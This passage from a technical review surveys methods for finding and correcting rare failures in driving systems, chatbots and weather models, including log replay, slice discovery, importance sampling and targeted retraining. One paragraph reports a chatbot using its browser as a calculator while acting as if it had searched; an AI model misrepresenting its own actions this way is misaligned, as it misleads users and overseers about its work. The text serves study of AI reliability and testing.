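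The evidence on that point comes mainly from single events. For example, a learned ensemble called GenEPS gave better probabilistic forecasts of northern China's exceptional heatwave in June 2023 than ECMWF's physics-based ensemble did, though the averages of both ensembles were too cool in the north-east of the region. Messori and colleagues found no systematic test of probabilistic models on record-breaking weather, and most of the favourable studies of these models come from their own developers. Testing FGN or GenCast on a set of record-breaking events like that of Zhang and colleagues would show whether the newer training method reduces the underestimate. Retraining one of them without strong cyclones would show whether it can forecast cyclones stronger than any in its training data.

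## Finding rare failures before and after release

Developers have to search logs, test results, live use and simulators for the scenes that a particular car will handle badly or the questions that a particular chatbot will answer wrongly. No public record lists these cases, whereas weather researchers can look up the strongest storms in one.

### Mining and replaying logs

Waymo's cars record millions of miles in which almost nothing unusual happens. *WOD-E2E* (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company searched its logs for difficult scenes to publish as a data set. The scenes are divided into 11 categories, nine of which have written rules, such as a cyclist losing control nearby or an animal being on the road. The rules use labels that Waymo's software adds automatically, such as the positions and predicted movements of nearby road users. Another category holds hand-picked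 scenes, which Google's Gemini model helped find by searching for particular unusual objects, and the last holds scenes that fit no other category.

In one set of logs covering 6,391,012 miles, the automatic search kept 6,888 miles, or 0.1%. Human reviewers accepted about 30% of those, leaving roughly 2,000 miles, or 0.03% of the original logs.

These figures show how many false alarms the search raised but not how many rare scenes it missed, because the reviewers looked only at what it had kept. If one in 10,000 of the discarded miles contained a rare scene, the search missed about 640 such miles, nearly a quarter of the total. The missed scenes may also be the worst ones, since the rule for debris cannot find a mattress on the road if the software does not detect it.

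Mining finds rare scenes, but developers still have to test whether the car fails in them. The usual open-loop measure, distance from the recorded path, works badly when a scene allows several safe responses. Waymo therefore had trained raters score three possible paths per scene from 0 to 10, and it scores a model's plan by how closely the plan follows one of them. Across 19 submitted models, this score correlated only mildly with the usual measure.

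Developers can test a new chatbot model by replaying logs of old conversations with it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI with about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. Automatic graders counted instances of 20 known kinds of misbehaviour in the replies, and a separate automatic audit looked for new kinds.

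In a retrospective test, the audit found a fault that nobody had been tracking when GPT-5.1 was released. The model used its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for the answer. This result is encouraging, but it is only one example, and the fault was fairly common. The replay also underestimated how often the later GPT-5.4 would do the same thing, predicting 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies when the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of that error to differences between the replay software and the live product.

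Replaying old conversations with a new model can reveal only the failures that those conversations trigger. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a replay of one million. Old conversations also don't include uses that only the new model makes possible.

### Ranking cases by rarity and error

Written rules find only the kinds of scene that someone has described. Xia and colleagues, whose walking-route model appeared in the first section, avoided such rules by giving every episode two scores. Their rarity score is

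s = Σₐ ln[(N + 1)/(DF(a) + 1)] / √|F|

where N is the number of episodes, F is the set of features in the episode, and DF(a) is the number of episodes that contain feature a. A feature combines an object, its rough position and the walker's movement. The second score is the model's error, measured as the distance between its planned path and the walker's actual one.

The two scores together suggest what to do about an episode. Rare, hard episodes are a reason to collect more data of their kind. Common, hard episodes suggest that the model lacks capacity or information, and rare, easy ones need no action. To look for causes, Xia and colleagues grouped the hard episodes by content and had a larger model judge where the planning had gone wrong. The larger model was also shown what happened next. When the walker stopped in a dense crowd, the fault was usually in the planned path itself. Around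 scooters and cyclists, it was more often in predicting how others would move.

The rarity formula gives higher scores to crowded scenes. A feature found in 1% of episodes contributes about 4.6, and one found in 0.01% contributes about 9.2. An episode with nine 1% features scores 13.8, while an episode whose only feature is a 0.01% one scores 9.2. An empty street, which the driving models of Jeon and colleagues handled poorly, would rank low. The error score also penalises routes that were just as safe as the walker's.

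### Searching test results for weak slices

A long list of separate errors is hard to act on, so slice discovery programs look for what the errors have in common. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) defines an error slice as a group of inputs whose average error exceeds the overall average by more than a chosen margin. The inputs should also be similar enough for a person to see what they share. The search needs data from outside the training set because a large model gets nearly all its training examples right.

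*HiBug2* (2025) labels images with tags and examines combinations of tags to find weak slices, which are groups of images on which a model has low accuracy. One weak slice contained sitting white teddy bears. When the researchers fixed it, accuracy also rose on weak slices that shared one of its tags, so several weak slices may share a cause.

*CB-SLICE* (2026) uses the concepts on which a model bases its answer, so it can separate cases where the model misidentified a concept from cases where it identified every concept correctly but the combination was rare. This distinction helps in choosing a remedy, but the method requires a list of concepts in advance.

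Searching many slices also produces false discoveries. Suppose a model gets 5% of all images wrong and a test set contains 1,000 slices of 20 images each. Even if the model is equally good on every slice, about 75 slices will show three or more errors, at least three times the average rate. *GH-ESD* (2025) aims to reduce this problem by testing a hypothesis, such as that small objects cause errors, and checking whether the error rate rises steadily as images fit the hypothesis better. Developers can also test a suspected slice on new data. No standard test shows which discovery method is best, because nobody has a list of the true slices.

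Slice discovery can reveal weaknesses that no one suspected, including in groups of patients that hospital records do not identify. But it cannot find failures in conditions missing from the test set, such as snow. *FailureAtlas* (2025) avoids this limit for text-to-image models by writing new prompts instead of relying on an existing test set. However, the number of possible prompts is vast, and each test requires generating an image, which is slow and takes a lot of computation.

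### Triggers in the running system

After release, a system receives far more inputs than anyone can review, so developers program it to flag a small share of them. It may flag an input when its confidence is low, when two models disagree or when a person takes over.

Sending only low-confidence answers to a reviewer misses errors that the model makes with high confidence. If the reviewer sees only answers with a confidence below 80%, a wrong answer with a confidence of 99% goes through. As Koopman warned, rare inputs are prone to such errors. When Sun and colleagues trained models without strong cyclones, all the models' forecasts underestimated the strength of Hurricane Lee, so neither the spread of the forecasts nor a comparison of the models would have revealed the error.

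Disagreement between models reveals an error only if the second model does not make the same one. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, consider two models that judge whether claims are true. If their error rates on false claims are p₁ and p₂ and the correlation between their errors is ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁) · p₂(1 − p₂)]

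If two models have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are uncorrelated, both are wrong on 0.5% of the claims, and checking where they disagree catches 90% of the better model's errors. If their errors have a correlation of 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues measured for language models' written answers, both are wrong on 2.1% of the claims, and the same check catches 57% of the better model's errors. It catches none of them if the weaker model makes all the same errors.

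Choosing models from different families helped little. In one set of tests, it reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the models' judgements, that share rose slightly.

Some errors shared by two models can be detected without knowing the right answer, because the models contradict themselves. If both accept that 61 is smaller than 72 and also that 61 is larger than 72, they must share an error. But if both accept only the false claim, there is no contradiction, and their agreement looks the same as agreement on the truth.

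Adding more models does not solve the problem, because models often choose the same wrong answers. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. If 15 models were each right 80% of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right on more than 99% of questions.

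A human takeover can catch a confident error because it does not depend on the model's confidence. But someone must be watching and notice the danger in time, and a robotaxi without a safety driver has no one at the wheel. Takeover records also include cases that the car would have handled safely and omit mistakes without visible consequences, such as running a stop sign at an empty junction.

### Searching a simulator

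In a simulator, developers can make dangerous scenarios as common as they like. To find out how often the system would fail in real use, they then have to correct for the exaggeration. Importance sampling does this with the estimate

failure rate ≈ (1/k) Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where k is the number of simulated scenarios, h(xᵢ) is 1 if the system fails in scenario xᵢ and 0 if it does not, p is a scenario's probability in real use, and q is its probability in the simulator. The distribution q is called the proposal.

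Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a van in one of every 10,000 real scenarios, and developers include this event in 500 of 1,000 simulated scenarios. Each simulated van scenario is weighted by its real frequency divided by its simulated frequency, or 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. If the car fails in 100 of the van scenarios and none of the others, the estimated failure rate is 100 × 0.0002/1,000, or 2 in 100,000. With ordinary sampling, developers would need about 50,000 scenarios to expect one failure.

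Now suppose the car also fails whenever a scooter has fallen over in its lane, which happens equally often in reality. The developers have not thought of this, and their proposal produces it only once in 100,000 scenarios. The true failure rate is 12 in 100,000, but 99% of such tests will contain no fallen scooter and will give an estimate of about 2 in 100,000. The other 1% will give an estimate of about 1,000 in 100,000, because a single fallen scooter has a weight of 10. The estimates average out to the true rate, even though almost every individual test gets it wrong. If the proposal never produces fallen scooters, the estimate stays too low however many scenarios the developers run.

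The ideal proposal distribution would generate only failures, in proportion to their real frequency, but building it would require already knowing all the failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) approximate this distribution for harmful answers from language models. They alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers more likely, sample from the altered model, and reweight the results. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but used a tenth to a twentieth as many samples.

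The reference values came from 10,000 ordinary answers per request, which is too few to check estimates far below 1 in 10,000. One such estimate, for a harmful request to the model Phi-4, was 5 in a trillion, but the estimate for a paraphrase of the same request was 1.5 in 1,000. Even a precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the probability for another.

Developers can also estimate the probability of a rare event by dividing the path to it into stages. If each of six stages has a 10% chance of following from the last, the final event has a one-in-a-million chance, but each stage is common enough to measure. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to estimate how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, in some cases with only 200 queries. Its prompts are artificial, so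 the results allow comparisons between models but do not give failure rates in real use.

Weather researchers use a similar method. They score simulations by how likely they seem to reach an extreme event, then copy the promising ones and stop others. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) took the score from a learned weather model's forecasts and ran the simulations in a simple physics-based climate model. For week-long heat waves in France and the US Midwest, 400 simulations gave accurate return periods (the average time between events of at least a given strength) of up to 50,000 years, compared with about 50 years for an ordinary set of 400. For events with a return period of 10,000 years, the method needed about 100 times less computation by most measures.

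When the researchers used the current temperature as the score instead, the results levelled off beyond about 100 years and falsely suggested that heat waves have a maximum strength. Simulations heading towards the worst heat waves were not yet hot, so the method failed to favour them. The learned model was a useful guide even though its estimates of how often extreme heat occurs were wrong. The study did not test whether the climate model's frequencies match those in the real world.

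A search for failures can also ignore how probable they are. Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, started with Hurricane Fiona, which moved north over the Atlantic to Canada in 2022. They aimed to produce very low pressure near where Hurricane Sandy struck the US East Coast in 2012. Using a model that combines physical equations with a learned component, they calculated how small changes to the initial weather would affect the storm, adjusted the initial weather, and repeated this 1,000 times. The altered Fiona turned west towards the coast and reached 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. The method produced similar storms from four other hurricanes.

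Hakim and Agrawal stress that this does not show how likely such a storm is. None of 1,000 forecasts with random changes of similar size came close to it. The result also depends on how heavily the search penalises changes to the starting state, and a tenfold higher penalty weakened the storm to 950 hPa. The model's grid was too coarse to represent the core of a hurricane, though two finer versions still produced storms stronger than Sandy. Automated red-teaming, in which a program searches for prompts that make a language model misbehave, also finds failures without showing how often they would occur, as Eshra and colleagues note.

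### Extrapolating from a small test

Developers may want to forecast failures that are too rare to appear in their tests. Jones and colleagues forecast them by measuring the probability p that a query produces a harmful answer, even if all the answers they sample are harmless. They convert p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p.

Extreme-value theory shows that the largest values in big samples from many different distributions follow one of only three forms. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel form, partly by analogy with scaling laws. If S(ψ) is the share of queries with a score above ψ, this form implies that for high scores

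ln S(ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit this straight line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to the number of queries expected in use. Along the line, −ln p for the worst query shrinks by the same factor each time the number of queries grows tenfold. Suppose −ln p is 12 for the worst of 100 queries and 6 for the worst of 1,000, which correspond to chances of a harmful answer of 0.0006% and 0.25%. The line then predicts 3 for the worst of 10,000 and 1.5 for the worst of 100,000, or chances of 5% and 22%, even though the model looked safe in testing.

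When 900 queries were used to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts for dangerous chemical and biological information were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all test sizes, 72% were that close. The average error on a logarithmic scale was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. About a third of the forecasts were too low, which is dangerous because it understates the risk. Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence because that takes little computation. In a smaller test with sampled answers, the average error was only a factor of about 1.5.

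These forecasts assume that the tail keeps its shape beyond the test. Suppose one query in 50,000 exploits an unrelated weakness and always causes a failure. A test of 1,000 queries has a 98% chance of containing no such query, and a line through the ten highest scores from other queries cannot predict it. Jones and colleagues drew the test queries and the simulated deployment from the same source, so they did not test what happens when users change their behaviour. Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts for unseen queries, but they randomly divided paraphrases of 309 requests between the test and the unseen set. For most unseen queries, the test therefore probably contained a paraphrase of the same request.

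A few extreme values are a weak basis for a forecast. When Lancelin and colleagues fitted extreme-value curves to sets of 400 heat-wave simulations, the results varied widely between sets. For return periods of around 10,000 years, the uncertainty range was up to four times as wide as with their own method.

### Finding failures that nobody has thought of

A method can reveal an unforeseen kind of failure only if it has an input that causes the failure and a way to recognise it without a prior description.

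| Method | Source of inputs | What identifies a case |
|---|---|---|
| Mining logs with rules | Recorded use | A description of the scene |
| Replaying logs with an open audit | Recorded use | The auditor's judgement |
| Ranking by error | Recorded use | Distance from what a person did |
| Slice discovery | Test set | Wrong answers with something in common |
| Confidence or disagreement | Live use | Doubt within or between models |
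| Human takeover | Live use | A person's judgement |
| Searching a simulator | Simulator | A measure of failure fixed in advance |
| Extrapolation | Small test | A measure of failure fixed in advance |

Open audits, error rankings, slice discovery and human takeovers are best suited to finding unanticipated failures, because none of them needs a description of the failure. The first three can find only failures that occur in the data they examine, while takeovers draw on the far larger volume of live use. A simulator can produce events that have never happened, but only from the objects and behaviour its designers included. A search may then find an unexpected route to a familiar outcome, such as the changes in the surrounding weather that turned Hurricane Fiona towards the coast. Extrapolation estimates the probability of a failure but gives engineers no example of it to fix.

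## Correcting rare failures with targeted data and training methods

Once developers know of a failure, they can train the system to handle the case, which requires suitable examples and a training method that gives those examples enough influence. They can instead keep the system from having to handle the case by using fixed rules, physical equations, human help or limits on where the system may work.

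### Choosing which examples to collect

In active learning, developers use the model's uncertainty to decide which unlabelled inputs people should label next. A common rule picks the inputs with the highest entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p runs over the probabilities the model gives to the possible answers. Suppose a pool of a million unlabelled scenes contains ten rare ones, and the budget covers 10,000 labels. Random selection finds 0.1 of the ten on average. Active learning finds all ten if they are among the 1% of scenes with the highest entropy, but it will probably find none if the model is confidently wrong about them, just as a low-confidence trigger would miss them in live use.

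In *OpenLongTail*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared random and targeted data for the driving model Alpamayo R1. They tested the model in a closed-loop simulator on rare events, such as work zones and unusual vehicles. Many recordings of rare events come from a single front camera, so they also tried generating the missing side views.

| Training data | Driving score | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
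| Original model | 0.534 | 58.8% |
| Further training on 10,000 random recordings | 0.716 | 11.1% |
| With unusual scenes, real side views | 0.764 | 0% |
| With unusual scenes, generated side views | 0.748 | 0% |
| With Waymo's unusual scenes as well, generated side views | 0.748 | 5.6% |

Random recordings produced most of the improvement, perhaps because they adapted the model to the cameras and roads used in the test. Unusual scenes added a smaller gain. The paper mentions 53 events, but the collision rates are consistent with a test of only 17 or 18 events, so the 5.6% rate probably represents a single collision.

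The Waymo scenes improved the scores for cyclists, unusual vehicles and work zones but lowered the score at complex intersections from 0.747 to 0.699. Liu and colleagues attribute the drop to a mismatch between the complex intersections in the two collections. Those where people or cones direct traffic were common in the first collection but scarce in Waymo's.

Targeted data can also become too narrow. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes further training of two language models on failures that an automatic search found. Performance on error-prone questions improved until the training set reached about 150 to 200 examples, then declined slightly, while general performance stayed stable. Xia and colleagues got their best results on hard walking routes by mixing hard and random episodes, which may prevent this narrowing.

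### Giving rare examples more weight

Developers can also increase the influence of the rare examples they already have. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, describe three ways to balance a common class with a rare one. Developers can discard common examples until the classes are equal in size, show the model the rare examples more often, or multiply the loss on the rare examples. Multiplying gives the class-weighted loss

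(1/N) Σᵢ w(yᵢ) · L(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ)

where w is 1 for the common class and γ for the rare one, and γ is the size of the common class divided by the size of the rare one. On average, this has the same effect as showing the rare examples γ times as often.

Group distributionally robust optimisation, or group DRO, looks only at the group with the highest loss. If R_g(θ) is the average loss in group g, it searches for

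min_θ max_g R_g(θ)

A one-parameter model shows how these methods shift the optimum. Let θ set how hard a car brakes, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Common scenes make up 99% of the data and have a loss of θ², so not braking is best. Rare scenes make up the other 1% and have a loss of (θ − 1)² + 0.2, so full braking is best but still leaves a loss of 0.2.

| What training minimises | Best θ | Loss, common scenes | Loss, rare scenes | Average loss |
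|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average loss | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 1.18 | 0.012 |
| Class-weighted loss (γ = 99) | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.252 |
| Loss of the worst group | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.360 |

Under ordinary training, the rare scenes have almost no effect on θ. Weighting moves θ to the midpoint, and group DRO moves it further, until both groups have the same loss. The average loss under group DRO is 30 times as high as under ordinary training.

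The groups conflict here because they share one parameter. A large network can learn a separate response for each group, which removes the conflict but can also make the weights ineffective. If the network fits every training example perfectly, every loss is zero, so the weighted sum is zero whatever the weights, and so is the loss of the worst group. Neither objective then distinguishes a network that has memorised its rare examples from one that will also recognise new ones.

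Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, found this in the hair-colour task described earlier. Under standard settings, ordinary training and group DRO both fitted the training data almost perfectly, and both reached only 41.1% accuracy on the worst group in testing. Adding a strong penalty on large parameter values prevented a perfect fit and raised group DRO's worst-group accuracy to 86.7%. Ordinary training with the penalty reached only 37.8%, so the network needed both the penalty and the new objective. Average accuracy with the penalty was 93.5% for group DRO and 95.8% for ordinary training. In the task with water birds, group DRO raised worst-group accuracy from 60.0% to 76.9% even under standard settings, so a perfect fit does not always cancel the benefit.

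The effect of simple weights fades in a similar way. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) tested weights from 256:1 to 1:256 and found a clear effect early in training that mostly disappeared as training continued. Penalizing large parameters restored part of the effect.

Discarding common examples avoids the problem because the model no longer trains on the surplus. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) notes that in large networks this has worked where weighting the minority failed. But if one class is 99 times as large as the other, balancing them this way discards 98% of the data.

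Retraining only the network's last layer on balanced examples takes less compute. This works if the earlier layers have learned the useful features and the last layer relies too much on a shortcut. Hill and colleagues found that the examples must be better balanced than the original training data, since retraining on examples with the same balance brought no improvement.

All these methods require someone to define the classes or groups, and the wrong groups can make a model worse. In *Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) built a set of chest X-rays in which the presence or absence of a pacemaker was a misleading clue to fluid around the lungs. The clue gave the right answer for 95% of the training images of one sex and 80% of those of the other, and the model's accuracy differed between the sexes. Balancing the data by sex does not fix the problem,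 because it leaves the clue as reliable as before.

They ran the same kind of experiment on three other tasks. Across all four, accuracy in the worse-off half of the test data averaged 70.5% with no remedy, 69.4% when they balanced the two halves, and 77.9% when they formed groups from the misleading clue and the correct answer together. Developers who see a gap between two groups of patients therefore have to find out what misleads the model before deciding whether to reweight those groups.

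### Synthetic and simulated examples

When real examples are too scarce, developers can generate them. In *M4World*, Cheng, Ye and colleagues (2026) studied lorries loaded with whole trees, whose branches hide almost the entire vehicle from behind. Hundreds of thousands of hours of driving had yielded fewer than five clips of such lorries. The team adapted a video generator to a few real clips, produced 500 synthetic ones, and added them to 50,000 ordinary clips. A detector trained on the ordinary clips alone found 1 of 99 labelled appearances of the lorries. With the synthetic clips it found 69, and its score on the regular test set barely changed, from 66.7% to 66.8%.

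The two training sets differed only in the synthetic clips, so those clips caused the improvement. It is unclear how broadly the improvement applies. Real recordings are so scarce that the 99 appearances probably show only a handful of lorries, perhaps including some that the generator had learned from. Cheng and colleagues tested no other unusual load, and their count of lorries found does not measure false alarms.

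Synthetic data can be nearly as effective as real data for training, but how the two compare depends on the model. *Digital Twin-Driven Real2Sim2Real* (2026) tested two detectors in one region. The first scored 48.8 after training on real data from the region, 45.5 on synthetic data that included copies of the region, and 40.0 on real data from elsewhere. The second scored 55.2, 49.1 and 50.6 on the same three datasets, so real data from elsewhere worked slightly better for it than synthetic data. Both detectors did best when trained on synthetic data and real data from elsewhere together. The ratio of synthetic to real images also matters. *Object Detection for Autonomous Driving in Chinese Rural Scenes* (2026) tested 13 detectors and found that one synthetic image for every two real ones worked better than equal numbers.

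Simulators offer more than generated pictures because a system can act in them and observe the results. In *Synthetic vs. Real Training Data for Visual Navigation*, Suomela, Kuruppu Arachchige and colleagues (2025) trained the same navigation program once in simulation and once on real recordings. On a real wheeled robot, the simulator-trained version's success rate was 31 percentage points higher. They identify learning by acting in the simulator as a key advantage.

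That advantage disappears if the simulator leaves out the feature that matters. *Developing AI Agents with Simulated Data* (2026) lists friction, changing light and sensor delays among the details that simulators often omit. A learned simulator, in which a neural network predicts what happens next, can also lack whatever its training recordings lack. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) trained such simulators on 200 seconds of a four-legged robot walking without falling. Singh then trained walking programs inside them and tested the programs in a separate physics model, where the robot fell over or stood still under every program.

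The missing falls are a plausible cause, but the recordings were also very short, with about 8,000 steps for training, while the original developers reported using 6 million. The simulator those developers released did produce programs that could walk. Singh then fine-tuned 18 copies of it on new data. All 18 predicted the robot's next movements more accurately than before, but 13 produced programs that failed, so short-range accuracy was a poor guide to whether a simulator was fit for training.

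*Should I Use This Synthetic Dataset for Training?* (2026) concludes that developers generally cannot judge the value of synthetic data from the simulator's output and need real data to test it. *Physical AI* (2026) adds that recordings used to fit a simulator cannot also show that the fit is accurate. This is a serious constraint when a case has fewer than five known recordings, because every clip held back for testing leaves one fewer for fitting the simulator.

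### Small additions for hard cases

Retraining a whole network on hard cases may worsen its performance on cases it already handles well (see the next section). *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes R2SE, a method that limits this damage by leaving the original driving model unchanged and training small additions to it.

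The team first runs the model on its own training scenes and ranks them by difficulty, a score that combines bad driving, perception errors and the entropy of the model's plans. Unlike active learning, this requires no new labels. The hardest 1% of scenes serve to train the additions. An addition changes a layer's table of parameters, W, to

W + AB/r

where A has only r columns and B only r rows. If W has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and r is 8, the addition has 16,000 parameters, compared with a million in W. The additions learn by trial and error in replayed scenes, with ordinary scenes mixed in, and training continues to reward imitation of human drivers.

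On the road, several additions each produce a plan, and the car uses either their plans or the original model's, depending on how much the additions disagree. The paper describes this rule inconsistently. In the text, the car falls back on the original model when the additions are uncertain, but in the algorithm it does so when their disagreement is low.

On 12,146 difficult test scenes, R2SE raised the driving score from 87.0 to 91.6 out of 100. Without the switch between the additions and the original model, the score was 89.7, so the switch accounted for about 40% of the gain. Training on only the roughly 500 scenes in which the original model had scored zero gave 91.2, almost the full gain. Widening the selection to the hardest 10% gave 90.9.

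These results probably overstate the improvement in driving, because the additions learned from rewards based on the formula used to score the test, and the other vehicles in the test did not react to the car. In a second simulator, where the car drove whole routes, its success rate on 220 difficult scenarios rose only from 67.3% to 69.5%, or about five more scenarios. Success at emergency braking rose from 83.3% to 90.0%, but success at merging fell from 58.8% to 53.3%. With a different base model, the score on hard overtaking scenes rose from 28.6 to 47.3, but the score on hard scenes with aggressive drivers or accidents fell from 44.0 to 41.2.

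### Whether a fix carries over to variants

After a fix teaches a car to stop behind a school bus in daylight, the car may still drive past one at night or when approaching from the opposite direction. Developers can detect these gaps only by testing the car on variants they did not use to make the fix.

In *FailPatch*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of test on robot arms performing tasks such as stacking bowls. For each task, they recorded 50 successful and 50 failed attempts by an existing model, and used a language model to mark when each failure began. They then trained a small addition to the robot's model to do nothing in normal states. When the robot model's internal activity resembled the start of a failure, the addition shifted it towards the activity seen in successful attempts.

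Average success rose from 49.5% to 60.5% in the standard simulated scenes. It rose by 9.5 points in randomly altered scenes, so most of the improvement carried over. The same addition trained only on successful demonstrations achieved 49.3%, no better than the original model, so the failed attempts contained information that more successful demonstrations did not. The repaired model still failed in about 40% of attempts in the standard scenes.

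Software repairs for AI agents carry over less reliably to new tasks. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks using a harness, a surrounding program that manages its tools and instructions. In *Harness-R1* (2026), several models saw the same ten failures, and each wrote one change to the harness. Changes by a model trained for this job raised the success rate on 1,270 unseen tasks by 8.9 percentage points. Changes by two leading general-purpose models lowered it on average, though results ranged from marginal gains to sizeable losses.

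*AutoSaddler* (2026) explains that such bad repairs get through because a repair that applies broadly and one that fits only a few examples can have identical results on the small batch that prompted them. One repair that did generalise was a rule for breaking ties in any request for the "most" or "least" of something, which addressed a whole class of requests instead of one failed task.

### Explicit rules and physical models

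Some knowledge about rare cases exists in written form, so a system doesn't have to learn it from examples. Kohaut, Divo and colleagues (2026), in *Driving, Fast or Slow?*, added traffic rules to existing models that predict how other road users will move. A language model translates the rules into a logic program. The existing predictor proposes six paths with probabilities p, and the program gives each path a share c of the total compliance score. The new probability is proportional to

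p · (6c)^w

If all six paths comply equally well, each c is 1/6 and the paths' relative weights don't change. A path with twice that c doubles its weight relative to an average path. A small network called the gate sets the exponent w to 0 where the rules are unlikely to help and to 1 elsewhere.

On 24,984 test cases, the rules reduced the average error of three predictors by only 0.2% to 0.3%. In the tenth of cases where each predictor had originally done worst, the reduction was 8.9 to 18.7 times the average. These cases therefore accounted for 89% to 187% of the total gain. The share exceeded 100% for two of the three predictors because their errors on the other cases increased slightly overall.

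Error on the worst cases still fell by less than 5%, and part of that improvement may come from how Kohaut and colleagues chose those cases. If a predictor's worst cases are partly due to bad luck, almost any change to its forecasts will tend to look better on them than on the rest. When Kohaut and colleagues randomly reassigned the compliance scores, the predictors got worse overall, which is good evidence that the rules carry real information, but they do not report that check for the worst tenth alone.

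Applying the rules in every case, without the gate, made all three predictors worse, because people do not always obey traffic rules and the program does not capture every exception. A perfect gate would have reduced the error 9 to 21 times as much as the real one did. With rules, developers do not have to search for examples, but they still need a way to recognise when a rule applies.

Physics-based components also work without examples of the rare case, as with record temperatures, but in weather forecasting they need much more computation and are usually less accurate on ordinary days. In driving, a simple physics-based component limits speed so that the car can stop within the distance it can see is clear. A car travelling at 20 m/s needs 40 metres to stop (v²/2a) if it can brake at 5 m/s², and 200 metres on ice that allows only 1 m/s². This limit protects against hitting a mattress or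 a fallen tree, even if the system was never trained on either. However, it makes journeys slower, and it fails if the car misjudges the road's grip or mistakes an obstacle for clear road.

### Abstaining and restricting use

A system can also abstain, which means giving no answer or passing the case to a person. If p is the probability that its answer is right, h the harm of a wrong answer and c the cost of a handover, the system should hand over when

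(1 − p) · h > c

If a mistake is 1,000 times as bad as a handover, the system should hand over any case in which its confidence is below 99.9%. This can greatly reduce the share of cases it handles itself. If a system is used ten million times a day and refers 5% of cases, people must check 500,000 cases a day. At one minute per check, that would occupy more than 1,000 people working eight-hour shifts.

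The rule also requires accurate probabilities, but uncertainty estimates often provide only a ranking. Singh tested an estimate based on disagreement among several networks that predict a robot's movements. The estimate was good at ranking forecasts by error, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. But only 4.6% of outcomes fell within one predicted standard deviation of the forecast, compared with 68% for an accurate estimate. Developers could use such an estimate to refer the most doubtful 5% of cases to a person, but not to decide whether a particular case is safe enough to handle without help. A person may not be able to respond in time in a moving car, so the car also needs a safe action it can take by itself, such as slowing down or stopping.

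Restricting the operating domain removes whole groups of cases. Suppose heavy rain accounts for 4% of a robotaxi service's hours and 30% of its serious failures. Suspending service in heavy rain reduces the serious failure rate per remaining hour by about 27%, because 70% of the failures remain in 96% of the hours. The company loses 4% of its service hours, and the public gains less if stranded passengers switch to more dangerous transport. The car or its operators also have to notice the rain in time.

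A restriction works only while the other conditions stay the same. *The Architecture of Errors* (2026) defines a deployment by a set of conditions over a chosen period and notes that a change in any of them can make new failures possible. A company that expands into a rainier city will again face the cases it had excluded, and its models will handle them no better unless it has collected data and trained for rain in the meantime.

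## Continued learning after deployment

Once a system is in use, its logs soon become the largest source of rare cases. Continual learning means training the model on this data after its initial training. It can teach the model cases that the original data lacked, but every update can also make the model worse at something it already did well.

### From log to new version

An update cycle usually has seven steps:

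1. The system logs its inputs, its outputs and what happened next.
2. Developers select a small share of the logs, using triggers such as low confidence or a human takeover.
3. People label the selected cases with the right answer, or later events reveal it.
4. Developers retrain the model on these cases, usually mixed with older data.
5. They test the new version against the old one.
6. They release it to a few users or vehicles first, and then to the rest.
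7. They monitor it for new failures, which start the next round.

Releasing an update in stages gives developers another chance to find faults, but mainly common ones. If 1% of ten million daily uses go to the new version for a week, a fault that affects one use in 100,000 will appear about seven times. A fault that affects one use in ten million has a 93% chance of not appearing.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe how the software company Cursor updates Composer, a model that writes and edits code, as often as every five hours. The team collects billions of tokens from Composer's use and turns programmers' reactions into rewards. It then adjusts the model's parameters and tests the new version before releasing it.

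This is still periodic retraining, because the parameters stay fixed between releases and each version has to pass tests first. A model that updates itself while in use is not tested before each change. Some advertising and recommendation systems learn from clicks this way. Chatbots and robotaxis generally run fixed versions that their makers replace from time to time. Chatbots that remember earlier conversations usually store text rather than change their parameters. Most medical devices also run fixed versions, although the US Food and Drug Administration's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) allows for software that installs its own changes.

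A faster update cycle helps most with common failures. Suppose a new kind of failure occurs q times a day, developers notice it the first time it happens, and a fix takes D days. The expected number of failures before the fix is 1 + qD. At ten failures a day, shortening the cycle from 30 days to five hours reduces this number from 301 to about 3. For a failure that occurs once every 100 days, the number falls only from 1.3 to 1.002.

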